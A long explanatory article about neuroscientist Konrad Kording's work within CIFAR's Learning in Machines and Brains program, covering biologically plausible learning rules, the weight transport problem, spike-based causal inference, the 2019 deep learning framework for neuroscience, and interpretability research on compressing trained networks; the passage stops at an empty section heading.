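# Konrad Kording and CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains program

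## The program Kording joined, and what he brought to it (2004 to 2017)

Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who treats the brain as a computational device and uses machine learning to study it. In 2017 he joined Learning in Machines and Brains (LMB), a program of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that brings together deep learning researchers and neuroscientists, and in 2022 he became its co-director. The program is part of what researchers now call NeuroAI, the use of neuroscience to improve AI and of AI to understand brains. Much of Kording's work in this area is about how a brain could learn by adjusting an enormous number of connections between its neurons so that behaviour improves.

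### CIFAR and its fellowships

CIFAR was founded in 1982 and is based in Toronto. Governments, foundations, companies and individual donors fund it. Its programs are groups of researchers who keep their posts at universities and companies. CIFAR's page *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists program members at Stanford University, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places, and its profile page *Konrad Kording* lists him at the University of Pennsylvania.

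A CIFAR program runs for a five-year term under one or two directors, with roughly 20 to 40 fellows and advisors, according to CIFAR's *Research Programs*. CIFAR can renew a program, and has renewed LMB four times. Members meet twice a year to present unpublished or unfinished work for their peers to criticize, and CIFAR covers travel and pays fellows a stipend, as Mann (2019) reported in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR's *Global Scholars Program Overview* (2026) still describes two meetings a year at which members share work in progress.

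Kording joined as an associate fellow. CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* describes the same scientific role for fellows and associate fellows, and both join by invitation of the directors and advisors. However, it lists annual research support, with no restrictions on its use, only for fellows. The appointment therefore probably gave Kording access to meetings and the people who attended them more than it gave him funding.

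### From Hinton's program to Bengio and LeCun's

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had belonged to CIFAR since 1987, when he became a fellow in its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society. He worked on artificial neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn from examples, at a time when most of the field doubted them and funding was unsteady. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to launch a new program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They proposed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the answer to build machines that learn in similar ways, as Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Yann LeCun was another early member. A summer school with 28 students followed in 2005.

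Hinton led the program for about ten years, until 2014 according to CIFAR's 2024–2025 impact report or 2013 according to its profile page *Geoffrey Hinton*. He later called the program "crucial" because it put good people in contact with one another (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*). Hinton was judging a program he founded, but he accurately described what CIFAR pays for.

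By the end of 2016 the program had its present name, Bengio and LeCun as co-directors and 38 members, according to Brain Canada, a charity that funds brain research. It had also become famous for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which Google and Facebook had by then adopted. Deep learning was the theme of the program's December 2016 meeting, held in Montreal in the two days before the main neural network conference. The program also still studied the brain. Another Brain Canada page, *Learning in Machines and Brains*, highlights Bengio's theorems and simulations on how the brain might learn in a way similar to the standard training method for deep networks.

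CIFAR appointed Kording an associate fellow in 2017. According to the University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *CIFAR Names Kording Associate Fellow*, the program had 32 other fellows. Kording described them as many of the world's leading deep learning scientists and said he wanted to work with them "to figure out how the brain learns." That goal was half of what Hinton's group had proposed in 2004, and by 2017 it received less acclaim than the other half.

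### How a network learns

An artificial neural network passes signals through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and sends on a number that depends on the sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training the network means changing its weights.

To train a network, researchers choose an objective function, F, a number that measures how well the network is doing. Learning raises F, or lowers it if F measures error, in which case the usual names are cost function and loss function. The gradient, ∇F, lists for each weight how steeply F rises as that weight goes up, and taken together these entries give the direction of change that improves F fastest. For a small change in the weights, ΔW, the effect on F is approximately

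ΔF ≈ ΔWᵀ∇F

The right-hand side multiplies each weight's change by the matching entry in the gradient and adds up the products. Suppose a network has only two weights and the gradient is (3, 4). The step (0.03, 0.04) points along the gradient and gains about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. The step (0.04, −0.03) is equally long but gains 0.04 × 3 − 0.03 × 4 = 0, because it is at a right angle to the gradient. A step of the same length that changes only the first weight, (0.05, 0), gains 0.15. A learner can therefore improve without knowing the gradient exactly, as long as its steps point partly along the gradient.

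Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. After the network produces an output, the algorithm works backwards, using each layer's effect on F to calculate the effect of the layer before it. Suppose F measures error, and a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. If the error rises at a rate of 0.5 as the first output unit's input increases, and at a rate of 0.3 as the second's does, then it rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 as the hidden unit's activity increases. The algorithm therefore adjusts the hidden unit's incoming weights to reduce its activity.

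This is a solution to credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to an outcome and so how it should change. The calculation used the numbers 2 and −1, which are the strengths of connections further along the pathway. A real neuron would need to know these strengths too, but no obvious biological process copies them back to it. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

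### Neurons with two places to receive signals

Sixteen years before he joined LMB, Kording, who then published as Körding, was working on the biology of backpropagation at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. Backpropagation requires each unit to hold both its activity, which it sends onward, and an error signal, which is used only for learning. Nobody knew where a neuron would keep the error signal, so many people thought the method was biologically unrealistic. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*, Körding and König (2001) proposed that pyramidal cells, the most common neurons of the cerebral cortex, could keep it in the apical dendrite, a branch that extends towards the surface of the cortex. Pyramidal cells also receive signals on basal dendrites, which are branches near the cell body. Körding and König implemented backpropagation in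 a model where the basal dendrites handle the activity and the apical dendrite handles the error signal.

Their companion paper, *Neurons with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration Learn Invariant Representations* (2001), sets out the physiology. In recordings by Matthew Larkum and colleagues, a weak current in the apical dendrite barely reached the cell body, but a stronger one set off a calcium spike, a long electrical event that made the cell fire a burst. Other experiments suggested that connections strengthen only when a cell fires in bursts, so Körding and König had their model neurons learn only during a calcium spike. In each round of the simulation, only the neuron with the highest apical potential in its group had a calcium spike, and it moved its weights towards its current input pattern. They showed the network bars at different angles and positions for 40,000 rounds, without labels.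 By exploiting the continuity of the images over time or space, the network learned responses that held steady while some features of the bars varied. The rule determines which neuron learns and when, but it does not calculate a gradient, so the other 2001 paper is the relevant one for multi-layer credit assignment.

### The brain as an optimizer

By 2016 deep learning had succeeded on a scale that made the comparison with brains more pressing. Kording, then at Northwestern University, took it up with Adam Marblestone of MIT and Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, put forward three hypotheses:

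- The brain optimizes cost functions. Neurons change their properties, for instance the strength of their connections, so as to get better at whatever the cost function defines as their role.
- The cost functions differ between brain areas and change over development. An infant might learn simple visual contrasts early on and faces a little later.
- Optimization works within a structure that already suits the problems an animal faces, with specialized systems for tasks such as short-term memory, the routing of information and the choice between actions.

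They acknowledged that the claim about optimization can easily become empty, since physicists can describe the laws of motion as minimizing a quantity too. They committed themselves to two narrower claims, that the brain can assign credit through many layers of neurons and that it has mechanisms, shaped by evolution, for specifying what its networks optimize. The second claim matters because animals get few labelled examples, and a general-purpose learner with none might never learn what the animal needs. A duckling that imprints on its parent, for example, has an internal template that can then supply goals for learning other skills, such as foraging.

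They argue that brains need efficient credit assignment because the simple alternatives perform badly. A learner could nudge one weight at a time, keeping the change if F improves and reversing it if not. This works, but it is very slow in a large network. The learner could instead nudge all the weights at once. With the gradient (3, 4) from the example above, the nudge (0.01, −0.01) changes F by 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. A learner that measures only this fall would reverse both changes, lowering the first weight when it should raise it. Such errors average out over many trials, but the number of trials needed grows with the number of weights. Nudging the activity of neurons is better, because the noise then grows with the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the number of connections. Backpropagation has no such noise for a given example.

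This shows why something like backpropagation would be useful to a brain, but not that brains have it. Marblestone and colleagues proposed a range of circuits that could approximate it and fitted what was known of neural wiring. They also acknowledged that genetic programming or purely local rules might be enough for some structures. Kording's CIFAR profile still describes his approach in terms of cost functions, optimization algorithms and specialized structures, the same division as in the 2016 hypotheses.

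He also criticised how neuroscientists usually work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of every transistor in the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some others stopped only one. But the transistors in this last group were not dedicated to a particular game, since each does a small job in a general circuit such as an adder. The methods found real structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even with complete data. A brain is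 not a microprocessor, and Jonas and Kording granted that removing transistors might have been more informative with behaviours simpler than whole games. Still, the result gave Kording a reason to look beyond larger datasets for explanations of the brain.

### What Richards and Lillicrap were building

Two of Kording's later collaborators had meanwhile arrived at an idea close to his from 2001. Blake Richards, at the University of Toronto Scarborough, and Timothy Lillicrap, at DeepMind, had taken a course with Hinton in the early 2000s that convinced them deep learning models captured something real about brains. In December 2017 they published a model with Richards's graduate student Jordan Guerguiev, without Kording as an author.

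Lillicrap had already worked on feedback alignment, which avoids the weight transport problem by replacing the mirrored feedback weights with fixed random ones. In the earlier example, two arbitrary numbers would replace 2 and −1. But such schemes had seemed to require a separate feedback pathway with an error signal for each neuron, and there was no evidence of one in the cortex. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) removed the need for this pathway by having feedback arrive at the apical dendrite and sensory input at the basal dendrites.

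Their network learned to recognize handwritten digits in two phases. In the forward phase it saw an image and responded freely. In the target phase the image stayed on while a teaching current drove the correct output neuron to its maximum rate and silenced the others. At the end of each phase the model averaged the apical voltage of every hidden neuron over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and converted it into a single number, which stands for a plateau potential, a prolonged electrical event like the calcium spikes of the 2001 model. If α(f) is the plateau in the forward phase and α(t) the plateau in the target phase, the neuron's target is

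target rate = forward rate + α(t) − α(f)

The difference between the plateaus indicates whether the neuron should fire more or less for that image, and the neuron can make the correction with information available in its own dendrites.

After 60 passes through 60,000 training images, a network without a hidden layer misclassified 8.3% of new images. One hidden layer cut this to 4.1% and two cut it to 3.2%, so credit was reaching the earlier layers. Adding more layers did not significantly reduce the error. Random feedback worked because the forward weights adapted to it. During the first pass through the images, the forward and backward transformations became approximate inverses, though Guerguiev and colleagues could not fully explain why.

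They acknowledged that nobody knows whether the brain has a teaching signal of this kind, and that the plateaus in the model are much simpler than real ones. In *Branching into brains*, a commentary published alongside the model, Shai and Larkum (2017) noted a growing impression that deep networks and brains are intrinsically different. Larkum had a particular interest in the question because both this model and Kording's drew on his work on pyramidal neurons. Richards said that simulations could not show exactly what brains do, but that these justified experiments.

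He made the remark in a CIFAR press release, which Therapy Toronto reprinted. The release describes Richards as a CIFAR Fellow and says the model also drew on research from Bengio's laboratory. It adds that the question of how brains learn was one of the main reasons for founding the program. The paper lists LMB among its authors' affiliations. CIFAR does not tie a fellow's annual support to any project, so its financial contribution to the model was most likely general support for Richards's research.

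## The Barbados workshop and two papers on how to understand a brain (2019)

From 24 to 28 February 2019, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers met at the Bellairs Research Institute in Barbados for a workshop on optimization in the brain. The resulting paper, with Kording and Lillicrap among its leading authors, proposed that neuroscientists explain brains in the way engineers explain artificial neural networks. That July, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) supported this approach in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by arguing that what a network or a brain has learned may be too complicated to describe briefly.

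### From a meeting to a framework

The joint paper *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, by Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2019. It grew out of "heated discussions" in Barbados between people with very different views, according to a web post of the same title by one of the participating laboratories. By March 2026, Scopus had recorded 663 citations of the paper.

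Richards was the first of 32 authors and Kording the last. Richards, Kording, Lillicrap and Denis Therien contributed equally. The authors credit Bellairs and Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio had co-founded, with supporting the workshop. They credit LMB with supporting the work but do not name it as a sponsor of the workshop. Four of the 32 authors, Richards, Bengio, Joel Zylberberg and Kording, list CIFAR as an affiliation.

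Neuroscientists have traditionally recorded from individual neurons, worked out what makes each one fire, and tried to build an account of the whole circuit from the results. A neuron in the visual system might respond most to edges at a certain angle, for example, a preference that neuroscientists call its tuning. Richards and colleagues argue for more attention to the three things that engineers specify when they design a network:

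- The objective function, which training improves.
- The learning rule, which determines how the weights change. Taking small steps along a gradient computed by backpropagation is one such rule.
- The architecture, which determines what units there are and which of them can connect.

An engineer who builds an image-recognition network specifies the three components and supplies the images, but does not decide what each hidden unit should respond to. That tuning develops during training. Two networks that start from different random weights can develop differently tuned units, although the same components explain both. If brains are similar, a catalogue of what neurons respond to describes what learning produced but does not explain it.

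Marblestone and colleagues had divided the problem in nearly the same way in 2016, before Kording joined the program, so Kording's main idea predates the workshop. Through the workshop, the idea gained many more supporters, and a set of hypotheses about the brain became a recommendation for how neuroscientists should work.

### Where learning should change the brain

The framework leads to predictions about where in the brain tuning should change most when an animal learns a visual task. Visual signals pass from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which is important for object recognition, and then to areas involved in decisions and actions. If all these areas adjust together to improve performance, learning new objects should change the early areas little, because cells that detect edges already suit almost any object, and the largest changes should occur in later areas,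 closer to the choice that earns the reward.

Neuroscientists had disagreed about whether learning changes the adult inferior temporal (IT) cortex at all. Some experiments found that training made IT neurons more selective, while others found little or no effect. Recordings from untrained monkeys already contain enough information to tell many objects apart, so a monkey might learn new objects just by using the same signals differently.

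*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three trained macaques with three untrained ones. The trained monkeys saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The 800 training images covered eight objects, including an elephant, a car and a chair, and varied their position, size, rotation and background. The monkeys' score on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0 means guessing, rose from 0.50 to 2.82. The researchers then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex in both groups while the animals simply looked at new images of the same objects, and compared pools of 159 recording sites.

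| Measure of IT activity | Untrained | Trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of single sites for particular objects (median) | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
| How strongly the activity grouped images by object | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| How accurately a simple decoder identified the object | 2.70 | 3.31 | 22.8% |

IT differed between the groups, but by much less than behaviour did. Sörensen and colleagues tested whether optimization would produce a difference of this size. They used existing image-recognition networks as stand-ins for untrained monkeys and trained them by gradient descent on the monkeys' 800 images. Of the 660 models they produced, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys. In 59 of these, the layer corresponding to IT changed about as much as real IT did on all three measures.

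The 59 models also predicted effects that the researchers had not used to select them. IT in the trained monkeys carried more information about an object's position and size, although the monkeys had never been rewarded for either, but not significantly more about its rotation. The models that matched IT best on the original measures also made the most accurate predictions about position and size.

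These results favour the framework, but the researchers compared different animals, not the same animals before and after training. Their models predict larger changes in the areas beyond IT, which fits the gap between IT and behaviour, but the researchers recorded only from IT. All the models learned by gradient descent. Their success suggests that optimization predicts the outcome of learning, but a brain could reach a similar outcome without computing a gradient as backpropagation does.

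### Hidden objectives, instincts and missing data

A brain can improve on an objective without representing it anywhere. Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w to give an output y, and the correct output is t. After each attempt, it changes w by a small multiple of (t − y)x. This rule reduces the squared error, (t − y)², without calculating it, because each change moves w down the gradient of that error. An obvious objection to the framework is that nobody can record an objective function as they would record a voltage, but a researcher who observed enough of these changes could work out what they improve.

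In practice, the evidence may fit several objectives. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on models of altered states of consciousness, cites a large comparison in which very different architectures and objective functions predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. Sörensen and colleagues found that networks were about equally likely to match IT whether they were first trained with or without labelled images. Recordings of activity alone therefore do not narrow down the objectives much. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for the signals that guide learning and studying how learning changes an animal's actions, which might distinguish the objectives better.

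Innate behaviour is a different difficulty, because a newborn animal can do things it has had no chance to learn. The framework can treat these abilities as part of the architecture, and evolution as the slow optimization that shaped it. But this leaves less for a learning rule to explain, and the traditional approach may work well where genes specify a simple circuit. Lillicrap and Kording accept that neuroscientists can build good models in simple domains, such as the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

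In Kording's microprocessor study, complete data and popular methods did not reveal how the chip worked. This is one reply to sceptics who might say that neuroscientists should collect more data on cells and circuits before attempting a general theory. A theory can also tell researchers what to measure, and measurements can count against it. For example, of the 208 models that performed as well as the monkeys, 149 failed to match IT on at least one measure.

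### The argument from compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording start by contrasting a network's code with its weights. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but beyond pointing to the weights they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand something. They therefore ask about compressibility, or how short a description can be and still work.

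Their simplest case is tic-tac-toe. It has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short set of rules is known for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves, with about 100 reasonable options at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games. A piece of knowledge that ruled out half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Some rules of good play matter more than others, but any short list of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. People have long written instructional books on Go without capturing the game.

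Image recognition has a similar problem. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody can understand how the smaller versions work either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the world. An adult knows, for example, that balloons can be rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, and no short rule generates these facts. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object and also store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that can do all this should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only labels photographs.

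The instructions for building a brain are more limited. Human DNA contains at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. Much of this is redundant, and most genes probably have little to do with the brain. This upper limit is still nearly 2,000 times the size of a network with 100,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each, so it does not show that the instructions are short enough to understand. But a human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and DNA is too small to list their strengths. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should concentrate on anatomy, development and learning rules, and ask how the brain "learns to work." This approach would explain how the learned details arose, though it would leave them largely undescribed.

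Many neuroscientists hope instead for an intermediate description of neural dynamics, the way activity across many neurons changes over time. Physicists do not need to track every atom in a gas, because temperature and pressure are enough for many purposes. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas each neuron may be unique and bear the effects of events as far back as birth. They accept that a simplified model might usefully predict eye movements, for instance, but doubt that one could perform a task as complicated as image recognition.

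But a description can be useful without performing the task. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, defends this kind of understanding, although she co-wrote the 2019 framework with 31 others. One of her examples is the idea that successive visual areas "untangle" images of different objects, so that later areas can separate them easily. This idea can't recognize objects, but researchers can use it to design experiments. Lindsay expects that both networks and brains have some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity. A network compressed to 100,000 parameters might already meet this modest expectation. The disagreement is mostly about whether a description has to reproduce a system's performance or only help people reason about the system.

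Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that brains might be more modular, closer to linear or noisier than artificial networks, and that any of these differences could make brains easier to understand. They also allowed that someone might eventually explain a network trained on ImageNet. In their acknowledgements, they thanked several people for discussion and inspiration, including the group at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and credited the US National Institutes of Health with funding, but did not mention CIFAR. Any influence the program had on the essay probably came through conversations rather than a grant.

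### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, now offers a more direct test of the argument. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

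One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later layer copies the type from that mark. Another circuit calculates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average and could cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers had predicted the mistake from a short description of the circuit before seeing it happen, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

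However, these networks were easier to describe because of how the researchers trained them. Sparsity made the models less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary dense models.

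Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had more success with a small dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and optimized the split so that only a few pieces matter for any given input. To check that the other pieces were unnecessary, they removed them in the combinations most likely to break the model. They understood some of the pieces well enough to change how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. But short explanations of how the model handles each input don't give a short explanation of the whole model, because different inputs use different pieces and a matrix can have more pieces than it has rows and columns.

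Larger models are even harder to understand. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the computation in its Claude models, even on short, simple prompts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles, and has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks without explaining why they form. Lillicrap and Kording had recommended studying how such mechanisms form.

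Some behaviours of small trained networks have short descriptions, which contradicts any general claim that trained networks can't be described briefly. The evidence has not refuted that claim for whole networks with a broad range of abilities. Some interpretability researchers have made brevity an explicit goal. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by its length as well as its faithfulness to the network. The length criterion is close to what Lillicrap and Kording meant by compressibility.

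Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, built a network with 60 million parameters to predict how neurons in macaque V4 respond to images. They then found comparably accurate models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and also achieved strong compression for V1 and IT. Predicting a neuron's response is a much smaller task than recognizing objects, so a compact model of a neuron does not imply a compact model of vision. But the smaller models were simple enough for Cowley and colleagues to study their workings. Asking what a single cell computes was still productive for dot-selective neurons in V4, because they used a model that detects dots to derive a hypothesis about the underlying circuit, which experimenters can now test.

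## Work with Richards on how neurons could learn (2018 to 2023)

Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues had urged neuroscientists to look for the brain's learning rules, but their 2019 framework did not depend on any particular rule. Kording was already working on a candidate with Benjamin Lansdell, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). They proposed that a neuron could estimate its causal effect using its own spikes, the all-or-nothing electrical pulses that neurons send one another. Kording, Richards and Guerguiev then used this idea to propose a solution to the weight transport problem.

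### Why random feedback falls short

The name of the problem goes back to a 1987 paper by Stephen Grossberg. If a matrix W holds the forward weights between two layers, backpropagation sends the error back through Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. A brain using backpropagation would therefore need feedback connections that mirror its forward ones.

In the earlier example, a hidden unit fed two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and the error rose at a rate of 0.7 as the unit became more active. Feedback weights of −1 and 1 would give −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the unit would become more active when it should become less active. Feedback alignment makes mistakes like this at first, but they become rarer as the forward weights adapt.

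This is enough in shallow networks. In 2018, however, Sergey Bartunov, Richards, Hinton, Lillicrap and others found that feedback alignment, which Lillicrap had helped to invent, did poorly in deeper networks and on difficult image tasks. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards set out to fix this weakness in *Spike-Based Causal Inference for Weight Alignment* (2019). They tracked the weights during training and found that feedback alignment did little to align those of the earlier layers. The error has to pass through every later set of feedback weights before it reaches these layers, so mistakes can build up.

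Feedback weights that match only the signs of the forward weights do much better. In the example, weights of 1 and −1 give 0.2, which is too small but has the right sign. But Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven point out in *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference* (2020) that the feedback connections would still have to get the signs from somewhere. In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published a proposal to make the same changes to both sets of weights until they converge. Critics replied that the brain would then have to transport the changes.

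A feedback connection could also learn the forward weight from the activity of the two neurons it joins. Mohamed Akrout, Lillicrap and others did this in 2019 by stimulating model neurons at random and measuring how the activity of one layer correlated with that of the next. Their neurons sent continuous values, however, rather than spikes as real neurons do.

### Comparing near misses

In *Spiking allows neurons to estimate their causal effect*, Lansdell and Kording (2018) proposed that the sudden jump in a spike is useful. Machine learning researchers usually consider it a drawback, because it is hard to pass a gradient through the jump. Lansdell and Kording developed their proposal over five years into *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* (2023).

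They treat credit assignment as a question about cause and effect. Suppose a neuron tends to fire at the same time as its neighbour, and only the neighbour's activity leads to a reward. The reward will be higher on average when the first neuron fires, although its firing contributes nothing. The neighbour is a confounder, something that affects the outcome and is associated with the supposed cause. A neuron could avoid this problem by adding spikes at random and checking whether the reward changes, but the extra noise can harm performance, and the neuron would have to know which spikes were random. Zebra finches have a circuit that seems to supply such noise while they learn to sing. It is unclear how neurons without such a circuit could solve the problem.

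Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a selective school raises its students' later earnings, since the students who get in may differ from the rest in many ways. But students who just pass the entrance exam are much like those who just fail it, so a jump in earnings at the pass mark is good evidence of the school's effect. This method is called regression discontinuity design. Kording had reviewed it and related methods for neuroscientists in 2018 with Ioana Marinescu and Patrick Lawlor.

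A neuron has a pass mark too, the voltage threshold θ at which it spikes. Let Z be the strongest input drive the neuron receives during a short period, which was 50 milliseconds in the simulations. The drive follows the neuron's voltage but does not reset after a spike, so it distinguishes an input that barely causes a spike from one that easily does. If R is the reward and p is a small distance from the threshold, the estimated effect of a spike is

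β = average R when θ ≤ Z < θ + p, minus average R when θ − p < Z < θ

The rest of the network is in nearly the same state in both cases, so the spike is the only systematic difference. A smaller window p removes more of the confounding but leaves fewer moments to compare, which makes the estimate noisier. Fitting a sloping line on each side of the threshold allows a wider window.

Lansdell and Kording first tested the method on two model neurons that received correlated noise. When the correlation was 0.5, a rule that simply compared the reward with and without a spike learned slowly or not at all, but the rule based on near misses succeeded. In wider layers, the near-miss rule's error hardly depended on the correlation, except at 0.99. But the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, and in a layer of 1,000 the estimates no longer pointed reliably in the right direction.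 Each neuron had to estimate its own effect on one shared reward. Lansdell and Kording acknowledged that learning this way would probably be much slower than backpropagation, and suggested building it into a system that also sends errors backwards.

The idea predicts that connections should change when a neuron comes close to its threshold, even if it does not spike, and experimenters have observed such changes. It also predicts that connections should stay the same when the input is far above the threshold, whereas in many models of voltage-dependent learning they get stronger. This conflict may not matter much, because a version that learned from every spike, however strong the input, did about as well in simulations when it used the sloping lines.

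### From a causal effect to a feedback weight

Guerguiev and colleagues replaced the reward with the activity of a single neuron in the next layer. A spike's effect on that neuron is proportional to the forward weight between the two cells, which is the value the feedback weight should have. The spiking neuron no longer has to separate its effect on a distant outcome from the effects of thousands of others. Once the feedback weights are right, the network can send detailed errors backwards through them.

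For neuron i and a neuron k that it feeds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. When the voltage of neuron i comes close to the threshold, a window of 30 milliseconds opens.
2. At the end of the window, the feedback connection from k to i records two numbers, the maximum input drive to i and the average change in the signal from k since the window opened.
3. Over many windows, the connection fits one line to the points below the threshold and another to the points above it, with the drive on the horizontal axis and the change in feedback on the vertical axis.
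4. The gap between the two lines at the threshold is β, the estimated effect of a spike in i on k.
5. The feedback weight becomes β multiplied by a scaling factor, which keeps the overall spread of feedback weights in the layer stable.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the line below it is 0.2x + 0.1 and the line above it is 0.2x + 0.5. At the threshold the lines reach 0.3 and 0.7, so β is 0.4. A cruder method might compare the average responses at drives of 0.5 and 1.5, which are 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is 0.6, which overstates the effect by half. The extra 0.2 comes from the slope, which may arise because the inputs that drive i strongly also reach k by other routes.

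### The experiments

Simulating spikes is slow, so the researchers used two networks with shared weights. At the start of each pass through the training images, a network of spiking neurons learned three sets of feedback weights, each over 30 seconds of simulated time. The researchers stimulated a random 20% of the neurons in a layer, changing the selection every 100 milliseconds, which kept firing sparse and made the causal effects easier to separate. They then copied the feedback weights to a conventional image-recognition network without spikes, trained its forward weights on the images, and copied these back to the spiking network for the next round.

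They used four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (a collection named after the institute, with small photographs of animals and vehicles) and VOC (photographs of everyday objects). On all four, the algorithm clearly outperformed feedback alignment and was about as accurate as backpropagation on training and test images.

On CIFAR-10, they also checked how many feedback weights had the same sign as their forward counterparts. Their algorithm did better than Akrout's method and much better than feedback alignment, especially in the early layers. A second measure adds up the squared differences between the forward weights W and the feedback weights Y:

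‖W − Yᵀ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2tr(WY)

The first two terms depend only on the size of the weights, so a network can reduce them by shrinking its weights. The last term depends on how well the two sets of weights agree, and the algorithm improved it far more than feedback alignment did.

These results show that near misses contain enough information to set useful feedback weights, but not that a spiking network can learn to recognize images this way, because the spiking network only set the feedback weights and a conventional network did the rest. Guerguiev and colleagues defended this shortcut by showing that activity in the two networks closely matched. The conventional network was also fairly small, with two convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns, and three fully connected layers. They compared their method with Akrout's only on how well the weights aligned, so the comparison does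 not establish which method leads to better image recognition.

The model also breaks Dale's principle that a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. Mirrored weights in general have this problem. Bredenberg and Savin (2023) explain in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* that if an excitatory neuron connects to an inhibitory one, the connection back has the opposite sign and cannot mirror the first. Guerguiev and colleagues replied that an excitatory neuron can still inhibit a target by exciting an inhibitory neuron in between, and that β could in principle capture this indirect effect. They left testing this to future work.

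Their paper lists CIFAR among Richards's affiliations but only Penn for Kording, who had been an associate fellow since 2017. Lansdell and Kording list only Penn in both 2018 and 2023. The affiliations don't suggest that the program contributed to the causal method, though it may have helped bring Kording and Richards together.

### A rival method

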